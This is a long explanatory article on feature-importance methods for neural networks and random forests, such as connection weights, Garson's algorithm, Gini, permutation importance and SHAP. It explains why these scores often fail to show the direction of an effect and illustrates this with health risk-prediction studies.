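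Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, explain why the match occurs. A feature affects the prediction only through the first-layer weights, so the second table can be written as

average gradient outer product = W₁ᵀKW₁

where K is the corresponding table of slopes for the hidden nodes' weighted sums. Both tables therefore contain W₁. This accounts for only part of the correlation. In one task the tables had a correlation of 0.93, which fell to 0.53 when they replaced K with a table that had the same overall strength in random directions. The rest comes from training, because each update to W₁ depends on the same slopes that make up K. Random starting weights do not have this connection, so large ones weaken the match.

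The outcome in that task was a sum of products of neighboring features, arranged in a ring of five:

outcome = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₄ + x₄x₅ + x₅x₁

The slope for x₂ is x₁ + x₃. The features follow bell curves centered on zero, so this slope is positive for half of cases, negative for the other half, and averages zero. Its mean square is 2. All five features are equally important by this measure, and none has a single direction of effect that the table could report.

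### When the weights and the slopes disagree

The ansatz began as an observation, and later work has found its limits. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version of it for linear networks, which have no bending function g. With L layers of weights and suitable starting values, W₁ᵀW₁ is proportional to the average gradient outer product raised to the power 1/L. With two layers this is a square root, so if the off-diagonal entries are zero, a feature whose mean squared slope is 16 times another's has a diagonal entry only 4 times as large. They also construct nonlinear networks that fit their training data as closely as desired but violate the ansatz.

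Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, offer an alternative that they can prove. It applies to networks trained with weight decay, a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. When training has converged, a small change in any weight no longer changes the total of loss and penalty. For the weight from feature i to hidden node k, this means

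λ × wᵢₖ + average of (slope of the loss at node k × xᵢ) = 0

Multiply this by wᵢₖ and add up the results for all the hidden nodes. The slopes at the nodes then combine into the slope of the loss for the feature itself, which gives

sum of squared weights from feature i = −(1/λ) × average of (slope of the loss for feature i × xᵢ)

The theorem gives a similar equation for every entry of W₁ᵀW₁. The values on the right-hand side can be positive or negative, but replacing xᵢ with −xᵢ also changes the sign of the slope, so the product stays the same.

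Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Their formula generally matched the weights more closely than the average gradient outer product did at the end of training, but it matched poorly during most of training. Their theorem also requires weight decay, which H2O does not use by default, so it does not cover networks trained with H2O's default settings.

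The two formulas usually agree, so Boix-Adsera and colleagues designed data to separate them. The outcome was

outcome = 0.02 × x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

All but about one case in 100,000 had the values (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rest had random values of 0, 1 or 2. In the common case, the slopes for x₁ and x₂ are 0.02, while x₃ and x₄ are both 0, so a small change in either one alone has no effect. Averaged over all cases, the squared slope is about 0.0004 for x₁ and about 0.000017 for x₃, which makes x₁ and x₂ the important features.

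The weights gave the opposite ranking. To predict the rare cases, the network has to reproduce x₃x₄, which takes larger weights because its coefficient is 50 times that of x₁x₂. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match to W₁ᵀW₁, the new formula scored 0.994 and the average gradient outer product scored below 0.068.

Real data are rarely this extreme, but risk models can contain features that strongly affect predictions for only a few patients. A rare disease could have large weights in a network because it sharply changes predicted risk when present, even though it doesn't affect most predictions. How high it should rank depends on whether the analyst wants to know what the network can respond to or what drives its predictions for typical patients.

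## Does keeping the signs of the weights recover the direction?

The connection-weight method keeps the signs of a network's weights, so its scores can be positive or negative. This makes it an exception to the rule that importance scores have no direction. Olden and colleagues tested it against Garson's algorithm in 2004 and recommended it over the other methods that ecologists commonly used. The sign of a score is correct in a network that works like a linear regression, but it can be wrong in other networks because the calculation ignores how the hidden nodes respond to actual patients' data.

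### Adding up the signed paths

For each hidden node, the method multiplies the weight from the feature by the weight to the output. The score is the sum of these products:

score of feature i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₘvₘ

The table shows the products for caret's test case, rounded to one decimal place.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through node 1 | −7.7 | +15.1 | +6.1 |
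| Path through node 2 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Path through node 3 | +23.1 | −12.2 | +0.5 |
| Path through node 4 | +4.7 | +3.8 | −1.5 |
| Score | +20.3 | +6.8 | +5.1 |

If we reverse the signs of the four weights to the output, the scores change sign too, becoming −20.3, −6.8 and −5.1, while Garson's percentages stay the same.

Paths with opposite signs also offset each other. Feature 2's effect through node 3 cancels most of its effect through node 1, so its score is a third of feature 1's. Garson's algorithm counts both paths toward importance. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* calls this potentially misleading.

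The sign flips and rescalings that make single weights arbitrary do not affect the products, because the changes to the two factors cancel.

Converting the scores to percentages can remove the direction again. *Day32* (csiu, 2017), a blog post that recalculates a published example, reports sums of 8.9, 63.3 and 19.5 for three features. Dividing by their total gives 10%, 69% and 21%. In caret's test case, the same step gives 63%, 21% and 16% both before and after we reverse the signs of the output weights, because the sums and their total both change sign.

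### Why the sign is correct in a linear network

Suppose the hidden nodes pass on their weighted sums without bending them. Leaving out constants, the value that goes into the output is then

v₁(w₁₁x₁ + … + wₚ₁xₚ) + … + vₘ(w₁ₘx₁ + … + wₚₘxₚ)

Collecting the terms that contain xᵢ gives xᵢ × (wᵢ₁v₁ + … + wᵢₘvₘ). The number in brackets is the connection-weight score, so in this network the score is a regression coefficient. If the output applies the logistic function to turn the total into a probability, the score is a logistic regression coefficient, and its sign and size can be interpreted in terms of odds.

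The result extends to networks with more layers. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) gives the general calculation, which starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time. A node's score is the sum of its outgoing weights, each multiplied by the score of the node it leads to.

When a network has several outputs, the sign of a feature's score for one output may not show how the feature affects that output's probability. Suppose a network has one output for death and one for survival, and converts them into two probabilities that add up to 1. If a feature scores +3 for death and +5 for survival, raising it lowers the predicted risk of death, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the outputs. NeuralNetTools shows the scores for just one output by default, so a user could see only the +3 and conclude that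 raising the feature raises the risk.

The sign of a feature's effect can also be certain in a network with nonlinear activation functions. The output of a tanh, logistic or rectified linear node never decreases when its weighted sum increases. If the product of the weights along every path from a feature to the output is positive, raising that feature cannot lower the prediction. All 12 products in csiu's example are positive, so raising any of its three features cannot lower the output, whatever the patients' values are.

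In caret's test case, each feature has at least one negative path. The direction then depends on how strongly each node responds. If node 3 is on the flat part of its curve for most patients, feature 1 loses its largest positive path, and the remaining products sum to −2.8.

### Reading the signs from a diagram

Some analysts read the signs from a picture of the network, called a neural interpretation diagram. NeuralNetTools draws one with black lines for positive weights, gray lines for negative weights, and thicker lines for larger weights, according to its guide on CRAN.

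*Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* (Kingston, Maier and Lambert) gives the usual rule for interpreting such weights. A path raises the output if its two weights have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. This is correct for a single path, but a feature in a network with 50 hidden nodes has 50 paths, and a reader cannot add them up by eye.

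They also write that two features interact if their weights into the same hidden node have opposite signs. This rule is unreliable. Features never interact in a linear network, whatever the signs of their weights. In a network whose only hidden node is tanh(x₁ + x₂), the features interact even though both weights are positive, because a high x₂ pushes the node onto the flat part of its curve and weakens the effect of x₁.

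Agreement between the diagram and the scores is weak evidence, since both come from the same weights. If the products of those weights don't capture how the hidden nodes respond, the diagram won't either. *Optimizing sonication-assisted hydrodistillation …*, a study of essential oil extraction, describes all the scores for the oil as generally positive effects and notes that the diagram is consistent with this.

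In 2002, Olden and Jackson proposed a test for removing connections that could be due to chance. In Kingston and colleagues' version, the analyst shuffles the outcomes, retrains the network and records the sums of products, then repeats this many times. The analyst then removes features whose original sums do not stand out from the shuffled ones. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* points out that removing insignificant connections makes the diagram easier to interpret. The test helps show whether a weight reflects a pattern in the data, but it does not correct for hidden nodes that barely respond.

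### What the simulations found

In Olden and colleagues' simulated data, the average similarity between the estimated and true rankings was 0.92 for connection weights and 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Connection weights were the only method that consistently ranked every feature correctly, and Garson's algorithm did worst.

These figures measure how well the methods rank features by importance, so 0.92 is not the share of features with the correct sign. The type of data also matters, because if the simulated relationships are close to linear, the network can behave like a regression, and the sum of products is then close to the true coefficient. U-shaped relationships would be a harder test.

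Kingston and colleagues used linear data, a series in which each value depended on three earlier ones:

xₜ = 0.3xₜ₋₁ − 0.6xₜ₋₄ − 0.5xₜ₋₉ + noise

They gave a network 15 earlier values as inputs and used the shuffling test to remove the irrelevant ones. The final network's scores were 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 with one training algorithm and 0.27, −0.69 and −0.57 with another, all with the correct signs. But the test had also removed every hidden node, so each score was a single weight from a feature to the output. The result shows that the network found the right relationship, but it is little evidence of whether adding products across hidden nodes recovers the direction.

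An earlier network from the same procedure still had all 15 features and two hidden nodes. Its error was 0.542, almost the same as the 0.544 for a network with only the three relevant features. The table shows some of its scores.

| Feature | True coefficient | Three features, no hidden nodes | 15 features, two hidden nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| xₜ₋₁ | +0.3 | +0.315 | +0.871 |
| xₜ₋₄ | −0.6 | −0.680 | −1.344 |
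| xₜ₋₉ | −0.5 | −0.555 | −0.987 |
| xₜ₋₁₂ | 0 | 0 (removed) | +3.498 |
| xₜ₋₁₃ | 0 | 0 (removed) | +3.530 |

The three relevant features still had the correct signs, but two irrelevant ones, xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃, had by far the largest scores. The predictions of the two networks were almost indistinguishable on a plot. That would be unlikely if xₜ₋₁₂ and xₜ₋₁₃ really had such large effects, so the hidden nodes probably weakened their influence.

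Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables to the nonlinear regression*, argued that most earlier comparisons shared the same methodological shortcomings. In a new simulation designed to avoid them, Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in every sample. This contradicts the claim by Olden and colleagues that their results generalize to other data. But Garson's scores have no sign, so they can't show the direction of an effect.

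Later papers have not settled the disagreement. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) repeats that connection weights outperformed Garson's algorithm in simulations. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors from multi-omic data* uses connection weights to study blood pressure, but notes that no importance method for neural networks is a gold standard.

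### Two failures with rectified nodes

Small networks can show exactly where the method goes wrong. Write relu(z) for the rectifier, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a network with one feature and two hidden nodes:

prediction = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The weights into the nodes are +1 and −1, and both output weights are +1. The prediction is therefore the distance of x from zero, so it is 3 when x is −3 or 3. But the score is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if the network ignored x.

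This problem affects yes-or-no features as well as U-shaped effects. If x is coded 0 or 1, the prediction is 0 for patients without the feature and 1 for patients with it. The feature therefore has a clear positive direction, but its score is zero.

A score near zero is therefore not enough to dismiss a feature. *Predicting age at onset of type 1 diabetes in children using regression* interprets positive and negative connection-weight scores as positive and negative relationships with age at onset. It also concludes that a family history of the disease has no substantial importance because its score is close to zero. Family history may indeed matter little in the network, but the score could also be near zero because positive and negative paths cancel when it is calculated.

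The sign can also be the opposite of the true direction. Suppose all the patients have values of x between 0 and 4, and the network is

prediction = −relu(x) + 3 × relu(x − 5)

The products are −1 and +3, so the score is +2. But the second node is active only when x is above 5, and no patient in these data has a value that high. For every patient the prediction is −x, which falls from 0 to −4 as x rises from 0 to 4. The score of +2 is the slope only for values above 5.

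Training may leave such a node in place, because small changes to its weights do not affect the loss if the node is inactive for every training patient. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) similarly notes that an inactive node's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance, and concludes that weight-based scores are unlikely to work well in deeper networks. NeuralNetTools can calculate connection weights for several hidden layers, but a path through three rectified nodes has an effect only if all three are active.

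Smooth nodes can cause the same error. In the NeuralNetTools example with two features, where only node 2 responds noticeably, the connection-weight scores are −0.93 and −0.21. Both signs are correct, but the scores differ by a factor of more than four, while the real effects differ by a factor of about 1.2. If the output weight of node 2 were −0.81 instead of +0.81, raising feature 1 would raise the prediction, but feature 1's score would still be negative, at −0.62.

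### Slopes at real data points

All these errors have the same cause. For one hidden layer, the slope of the value that goes into the output, for feature i and a particular patient, is

slope = sum, over the hidden nodes, of wᵢₖ × vₖ × (slope of g at node k for this patient)

The connection-weight score leaves out the last factor. That is harmless if the factor is the same for every node, as in a linear network. For a rectified node, the factor is 1 if the node is active and 0 if it is not. Averaging over the patients therefore gives

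average slope = sum, over the hidden nodes, of wᵢₖ × vₖ × (share of patients for whom node k is active)

In the example with values between 0 and 4, the −1 path is active for almost everyone and the +3 path for nobody, so the average slope is −1, which has the correct sign. Koenen and Wright note that the connection-weight method also ignores the constants, which partly determine when each node is active. The method needs no patient data, but its result therefore doesn't reflect which paths the network uses.

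Neural-network software already calculates slopes for training, so it can quickly calculate the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature for each patient. The analyst can then plot each feature's slopes against its values to see where the prediction rises and falls as the feature increases.

An average slope can hide opposite effects. The table compares three cases, with values spread evenly from −1 to 1 in the first row.

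| Network | Connection-weight score | Average slope | Average absolute slope | Patients with a positive slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| relu(x) + relu(−x), values from −1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| −relu(x) + 3 × relu(x − 5), values from 0 to 4 | +2 | −1 | 1 | 0% |
| A network that ignores x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The average slope can be zero both for a feature that matters for everyone, if its positive and negative slopes cancel, and for one that matters for nobody. The average absolute slope, which Kärkkäinen (2015) uses as an importance score, distinguishes the two cases but discards the sign. An analyst who wants both size and direction needs to report the signed slopes as well, or at least the share that are positive.

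Software may also hide the signs, as Koenen and Wright's innsight package does by default when it plots absolute values to summarize results over many cases. The package can also multiply each slope by the feature's value, which gives the feature's approximate contribution to a prediction. The sign of that contribution can differ from the direction of the effect. For example, if the slope is +2 and a patient's standardized value is −1, the contribution is −2, even though raising the feature would raise the prediction.

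Slopes describe the effects of small changes, and in some networks they vary sharply between neighboring points. Koenen and Wright describe a remedy, SmoothGrad, which averages the slopes at many slightly altered copies of a case. The average shows how the network typically behaves near that case, but not the effect of a large change.

For yes-or-no features, even correct slopes can point the wrong way, because no patient has a value between 0 and 1. Consider

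prediction = −x + 4 × relu(x − 0.25) − 4 × relu(x − 0.75)

The slope is −1 at both 0 and 1, but the prediction is higher at 1 than at 0 because it rises steeply in between. The analyst should instead enter the same patient's data twice, once with each value, and compare the predictions.

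## What have health studies learned from these rankings?

Health researchers have used importance rankings to see which facts about a patient a model relies on, and to find possible risk factors for further study. When their papers also report whether a feature goes with higher or lower risk, the direction comes from another source, such as a regression on the same data, a comparison of raw rates or existing medical knowledge. Two large British studies with the same lead author illustrate this.

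### Three models of early death

Weng and colleagues studied 502,628 volunteers in UK Biobank, who were aged 40 to 69 when they joined between 2006 and 2010. Of these, 14,418 (2.9%) had died by 2016. The researchers trained their models on 60 features from three quarters of the volunteers and tested the models on the rest.

One model was a Cox regression. It resembles logistic regression but predicts the hazard, which is the rate of death at a given time among people still alive. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the hazard by a number called the hazard ratio, so a ratio below 1 means higher values go with lower risk. The other models were a random forest of 200 shallow trees and a neural network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes.

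The researchers measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen person who died than for one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A Cox regression on age and gender alone scored 0.689, and the full Cox regression scored 0.751. The forest scored 0.783 and the network 0.790, with no significant difference between them.

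Each model then supplied a list of its 15 most important features:

| Rank | Cox regression (size of coefficient) | Random forest (mean decrease in accuracy) | Neural network (score from weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | Body mass index (BMI) | Smoking |
| 2 | Earlier cancer | Lung function (FEV1) | Age |
| 3 | Gender | Waist circumference | Earlier cancer |
| 4 | Smoking | Diastolic blood pressure | Alcohol consumption |
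| 5 | Chronic lung disease (COPD) | Systolic blood pressure | Digoxin prescribed |
| 6 | Lung function (FEV1) | Age | Gender |
| 7 | Type 2 diabetes | Body fat percentage | Warfarin prescribed |
| 8 | Coronary heart disease | Smoking | Deprivation of home area |
| 9 | Diastolic blood pressure | Earlier cancer | Air pollution at home |
| 10 | BMI | Gender | Coronary heart disease |
| 11 | Systolic blood pressure | Skin tone | Statins prescribed |
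| 12 | Deprivation of home area | Education | Chronic lung disease (COPD) |
| 13 | Ethnicity | Type 2 diabetes | Hazardous materials at work |
| 14 | Physical activity | Vegetable consumption | Education |
| 15 | Education | Fruit consumption | Lung function (FEV1) |

Only six features appear in all three lists: age, earlier cancer, gender, smoking, lung function and education. BMI ranks first for the forest but is missing from the network's list, even though the two models predict about equally well. The models may rely on different features, but the difference may also arise because the researchers used a different score for each model. To separate the two explanations, they could have calculated permutation importance for all three models.

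The Cox ranking has a weakness too, because the size of a coefficient depends on the feature's units. The model uses the logarithm of age, so the hazard ratio of 44 for age compares people whose ages differ by a factor of 2.7 (assuming natural logarithms). No two volunteers were that far apart in age when they joined. The hazard roughly doubles between ages 50 and 60, which is similar to the difference between women and men.

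### What only the Cox regression showed

The table gives hazard ratios for the six shared features and for three that the forest ranked in its top five. The direction of an effect is uncertain if the 95% confidence interval, a range that reflects statistical uncertainty, includes 1.

| Feature | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Higher values go with |
|---|---|---|
| Age (logarithm) | 44.00 (36.35–53.27) | Higher risk |
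| Earlier cancer | 2.58 (2.47–2.71) | Higher risk |
| Male gender | 2.17 (2.08–2.27) | Higher risk |
| Current smoking | 2.01 (1.91–2.11) | Higher risk |
| Lung function, FEV1 (logarithm) | 0.53 (0.51–0.56) | Lower risk |
| University education, compared with no qualifications | 0.75 (0.71–0.80) | Lower risk |
| Diastolic blood pressure (logarithm) | 0.73 (0.60–0.89) | Lower risk |
| Systolic blood pressure (logarithm) | 1.14 (0.94–1.38) | Uncertain |
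| BMI (logarithm) | 1.12 (0.99–1.27) | Uncertain |

FEV1 is the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second. It ranks sixth, second and fifteenth in the three lists, but only the hazard ratio of 0.53 shows that people with better lung function had a lower risk. Someone with twice the FEV1 of an otherwise similar person had about a 36% lower hazard.

The direction is harder to guess for diastolic blood pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading, which the forest ranks fourth. In the Cox regression, higher diastolic pressure goes with slightly lower risk when systolic pressure and the other features stay fixed, although a reader would probably assume that high pressure raises the predicted risk. The raw average is 82.2 for both survivors and people who died.

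However, a hazard ratio shows a feature's direction only in the Cox regression, and the forest may relate the same feature to risk differently. For example, the forest might predict higher risk at both very low and very high diastolic pressures. The ratio is therefore only indirect evidence of how the forest uses the feature.

Even this indirect evidence is missing for 11 of the 24 different features in the forest's and network's lists, which have no hazard ratio because the final Cox regression left them out. The 11 include three drugs from the network's list: digoxin and warfarin, which doctors often prescribe for heart conditions, and statins, which lower cholesterol. The network may predict a higher risk for people who take these drugs, because many of these people have heart disease, or it may predict a lower risk than for equally ill people who do not take them, and the ranking is compatible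 with either.

Raw averages cannot safely replace the missing hazard ratios. People who died had slightly less body fat on average than survivors (30.9% against 31.4%), but 61% of those who died were men, who usually have less body fat than women. The difference could therefore be due to gender.

Rankings without directions are also difficult to compare with earlier research. Weng and colleagues cite a US study of skin tone and mortality to support the forest's ranking of skin tone. Skin tone was relevant in both studies, but the ranking doesn't show which skin tones the forest associated with higher risk. In the Cox regression, Black volunteers had a lower hazard than white volunteers (hazard ratio 0.63), so the forest may have predicted lower risk for people with darker skin.

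The researchers similarly say the network's use of air pollution and hazardous materials at work is consistent with studies from China and Europe. Neither feature was statistically significant in their Cox regressions, alone or with other features.

They acknowledge in their discussion that importance scores can suggest that a feature is relevant but do not show the direction of its association with the outcome. They recommend studies designed to identify causes as the next step. A ranking without directions can still help researchers choose which features to examine in those studies.

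### Why the forest and the network favored different features

Numerical features fill the first seven places in the forest's list and nine of the 15 places overall. The network's list has only three numerical features, and the rest are categorical. Weng and colleagues explain that features with many values rank higher in forests because they offer more ways to split the data. They suggest that categorical features rank higher in networks because the hidden layers can use them to group similar people.

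The explanation for the forest is reasonable in general but probably accounts for little here. Features with many values gain importance mainly from splits that look useful by chance, and chance matters much less with 376,971 people in the training data and trees at most three splits deep. Correlation may matter more, because shuffling one of several correlated features can exaggerate its importance. BMI, waist circumference and body fat percentage are correlated, as are the two blood pressures.

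The way the software measured accuracy could also have affected the ranking. If it counted wrong yes-or-no classifications, a forest's accuracy could fall only slightly, because only 2.9% of people died and few leaves would predict a risk above 50%.

For the network, the researchers used H2O, whose importance method uses only the first two sets of weights. This network had four, so the scores left out the weights between the second hidden layer and the output. H2O also scores each category separately, so a feature such as alcohol consumption has several chances of a high score. Categorical features may therefore appear more important in the network partly because of the scoring method.

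Stephan, Hanselmann and colleagues (2025) later reported a similar pattern in different data. In *Development and validation of prediction models for stroke and myocardial infarction*, numerical features ranked higher in tree-based models, while features with several categories ranked higher in logistic regressions.

### A missing measurement labeled "protective"

An earlier study, *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017), did attach directions to some of its rankings. It followed 378,256 patients of British family doctors for ten years. None had cardiovascular disease at the start, and 24,970 (6.6%) developed it. The researchers compared four models with an established American risk calculator. The calculator had an AUC of 0.728, the random forest 0.745, logistic regression 0.760, boosted trees 0.761 and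 a neural network 0.764.

They listed each model's top ten features. They ranked features by coefficient size for logistic regression and by weights for the neural network. For both tree-based models, they described the score as the number of times a feature is selected for a split.

The description of these scores as split counts may be inaccurate. The researchers built the tree models in H2O, whose default score is the total reduction in squared error. Gender ranks second in both tree-based lists, which would be surprising for a split count, since a tree can split on gender only once along any path. The choice of score affects the order of the features, but neither score has a sign, so neither shows the direction of an effect.

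Even so, italics in the table of rankings mark some features as protective. One is HDL ("good") cholesterol, which ranks fifth in both tree-based lists. Another is "BMI missing", which is 1 if the patient's record contains no BMI and 0 if it does, and which ranks eighth for the network. The software for the network, caret, takes the absolute value of every weight, so the protective label cannot have come from the importance score.

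The label could have come from the raw data. BMI was missing for 3.48% of patients who developed cardiovascular disease and 5.87% of those who did not. We calculate from these figures that about 4.0% of patients without a recorded BMI developed the disease, compared with 6.8% of those with one. But this comparison does not hold the other features fixed, which the definition of direction requires. For example, patients without a recorded BMI may have been younger.

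Raw rates also do not explain all the labels. A family history of early heart disease was slightly less common among patients who developed the disease (5.00%) than among those who did not (5.51%). It ranks ninth in the logistic regression list, yet the researchers did not mark it as protective. They could check the sign of its coefficient in the regression, which they could not do for the network.

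Another possible source is the paper's diagram of the network. Its caption labels green lines as positive predictors and red lines as negative ones, with thicker lines for larger weights. But as explained earlier, the color of a single line does not show the direction of a feature's effect.

The label may also reflect what the researchers expected. They suspected from the start that a missing measurement might mean the doctor saw little need for it, because British family doctors often leave normal BMI values unrecorded. If so, a missing BMI identifies patients who already seemed healthy, and skipping the measurement would not make anyone healthier.

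The researchers could have tested the direction of the effect by changing only the "BMI missing" entry for each patient and comparing the network's predictions. They had replaced missing BMI values with the median, so the comparison would make most sense with BMI set to the median in both cases.

Missing data may also explain why ethnicity ranked in the top three for all four models. Ethnicity was unknown for 43.5% of patients who developed the disease and 57.1% of those who did not. This implies that about 5.1% of patients with unknown ethnicity developed the disease, compared with 8.5% of the rest. The models may therefore have relied partly on whether a practice had recorded a patient's ethnicity. A single score for the whole feature does not show which categories matter or which of them raise predicted risk.

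### How recent papers add direction

Several recent papers distinguish more clearly between importance and direction. Stephan and colleagues used German insurance records of 371,006 people with type 2 diabetes to predict strokes and heart attacks over three years. Their chart of the most important features has blue bars for positive logistic regression coefficients and red bars for negative ones. The bars for boosted trees are gray, and the researchers explain in the caption that tree-based models have no positive or negative coefficients.

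The chart shows which directions are known, but the researchers warn against reading too much into these directions. Visits to a gynecologist were important in several models and appeared protective, but the visits themselves probably do not prevent strokes or heart attacks. They indicate that a patient is a woman, and perhaps that she takes more care of her health.

In this study, logistic regression, which gives signed coefficients, was about as accurate as boosted trees. Both had an AUC of 0.71 for heart attacks, and the researchers recommend either for further testing.

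Other researchers put the forest's score and the regression result side by side. Lasong, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *Contraceptive ever-use among women of reproductive age in Northern Ghana*, analyzed 387 women and state that Gini importance does not by itself establish direction. Their table pairs each feature's Gini importance with its odds ratio, the number that multiplies the odds when the feature rises by one unit. The table includes these results:

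| Feature | Rank in the forest | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to contraception | 1 | 1.53 |
| Knowledge of contraception | 2 | 1.05, uncertain |
| Education above primary school | 3 | 2.72 |
| Richest third of households, compared with poorest | 8 | 0.49 |
| At least one living child | 10 | 2.95 |

Knowledge ranks second in the random forest but has no clear effect in the regression. Lasong and colleagues suggest that knowledge may matter only together with other features, such as a positive attitude, and note that they did not test this.

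The bias of Gini importance could explain this ranking more simply. Knowledge and attitude are scores that can take six and seven values, while the other features have only two or three. These two scores therefore have the most possible splits, and they rank first and second, as we would expect from the bias alone. A corrected Gini score would help show whether knowledge really contributes to the forest's predictions.

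Using logistic regression alongside a random forest does not always establish the direction of an effect. For *Prevalence, associated factors, and machine learning–based prediction of infertility among married women*, Zeleke, Belachew and colleagues (2026) surveyed 829 women in Ethiopia, 105 of whom reported infertility. They used logistic regression to describe associations and a random forest to make predictions. Women's occupation and education were among the forest's most important features.

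In a regression on education alone, the odds of infertility were 1.89 times as high for women with a diploma or higher as for women with no education. After adjustment for other features, the odds ratio was 0.54, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 1.30. The estimated direction reversed, but the adjusted estimate is too uncertain to establish either direction. A high rank in the forest doesn't show the direction either, so Zeleke and colleagues treat the ranking only as a measure of predictive contribution.

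### How common unsigned rankings are

Reviews of published models suggest that practice varies widely between medical fields. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* covers 121 studies, of which 61 used some method to explain their models. Of those 61, 45 reported importance rankings, nine used SHAP, and one used a partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes with a feature. Some may have shown the direction of an effect another way, since 23 of the 61 also used models that people can read directly, such as logistic regressions or decision trees.

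SHAP is more common in surgery. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026) found 56 studies that explained their models. Of these, 26 used SHAP, ten used coefficients, 16 used impurity-based scores, and three used scores based on altering the inputs, such as permutation importance. The last two types do not show direction, and about a third of the studies used them.

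*Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* reports that 22 of the studies it covers, about a third, used methods to show both contribution and direction. All but one of these used SHAP.

The usual global SHAP score is an average of absolute values, so a paper can use SHAP without showing readers the direction of an effect. Many papers also include a summary plot, which shows each person's signed contributions, colored by the feature's value. *CLE-SH* (2024) found such plots in 84.8% of 33 biomedical papers from one week in April 2024. In intensive-care research on sepsis, however, *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* reports that researchers usually presented explanations as rankings for the whole model.

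Some authors also misread the sign of a SHAP value. *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* describes a negative value as a protective effect. But when smoking raises predicted risk, a non-smoker can have a negative value for smoking.

No review cited here measured how often authors or readers infer a direction from an unsigned ranking. The closest evidence is about a related mistake, treating predictors as causes. In *Prediction or causality?*, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) examined 180 observational studies from leading journals in six medical fields. They found that 14 of the 47 prediction studies (30%) interpreted predictors as causes. One of the 14 presented a dementia risk score and concluded that a high BMI was protective.

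The share was higher in a review of research on drug-resistant tuberculosis and HIV. In *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025) found that 15 of 30 studies with a predictive question or method interpreted predictors as causes, and 19 proposed changing the predictors. Neither review reports separate results for importance rankings, so these figures don't measure how often people misread the rankings.

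### What reporting guidelines contribute

TRIPOD, the main reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, and TRIPOD+AI, its 2024 update for machine learning, help readers interpret the direction of an effect if a study reports one. Under TRIPOD+AI, researchers should define the outcome and describe how they transformed the data, so that readers know what a rise in a feature or in predicted risk means. In the mortality study, Weng and colleagues followed the original guideline and listed the categories of all 60 features. Their rankings still did not show the direction of any effect, because describing how features are coded does not give the scores a sign.

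*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* interprets TRIPOD+AI as requiring transparent explanation, and recommends SHAP or LIME, which approximates a model near one prediction with a simpler model. As an example, it cites a SHAP analysis of intensive-care patients with *E. coli* infections. The paper lists the most influential predictors as gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium levels, but does not mention whether high or low potassium raised the predicted risk, or which gender had the higher predicted risk.

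## Does a feature have a single direction?

An importance score can lack a direction for two reasons. In the smoking and exercise examples, the feature's effect had a clear direction in each model, but the score's formula discarded it. Adding a plus or minus sign to the score would help there. In other models, predicted risk rises with the feature for some patients and falls with it for others, so the feature has no single direction and either sign would be wrong for some patients.

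The direction can also depend on the question. A feature may be associated with lower risk across all patients but with higher risk among otherwise similar patients, and neither association necessarily matches what would happen if a doctor changed the feature.

### Effects that fall and then rise

Suppose a feature x takes values evenly between 0 and 1 and contributes (x − ½)² to a numerical outcome. Raising x from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers the outcome by 0.15, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the outcome by the same amount, and the average slope over the whole range is zero.

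Under Scornet's conditions, the Gini importance of a feature approaches the variance of its contribution, which here is

average of (x − ½)⁴ − (average of (x − ½)²)² = 1/80 − 1/144 = 1/180

A straight line with slope α has a variance of α²/12, which also equals 1/180 if α is +0.258 or −0.258. Gini importance can therefore be the same for a feature that steadily raises the outcome, one that steadily lowers it and one that does both. Permutation importance does not distinguish them either. If the model reproduces the contribution exactly and the analyst measures squared error, the score is twice the variance, or 1/90, in all three cases.

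The Gini scores match only when the trees are deep and the data plentiful. On a straight line, the first split contributes three quarters of the final score. On the U-shaped curve, a split in the middle contributes nothing, because both halves have the same average. The best first split is near 0.15 or 0.85, and it contributes 1/576, or 31% of the final score. In a forest of shallow trees, a U-shaped feature may therefore rank below a straight-line feature with the same variance. Readers can't infer the shape from the lower rank, since a weaker straight line could have the same score.

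### Body mass index and mortality

Body mass index (BMI), a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in meters, has a U-shaped relationship with mortality in many studies. In *Body Mass Index and All‐Cause, Cancer, and Cardiovascular Mortality in Adults*, Chen, Razieh and colleagues (2026) analyzed the medical records of 384,787 people in England aged 16 to 50. The table gives their estimates of a 45-year-old's risk of dying within ten years.

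| BMI | Without type 2 diabetes | With type 2 diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.4% | 17.3% |
| 30 | 2.4% | 3.4% |
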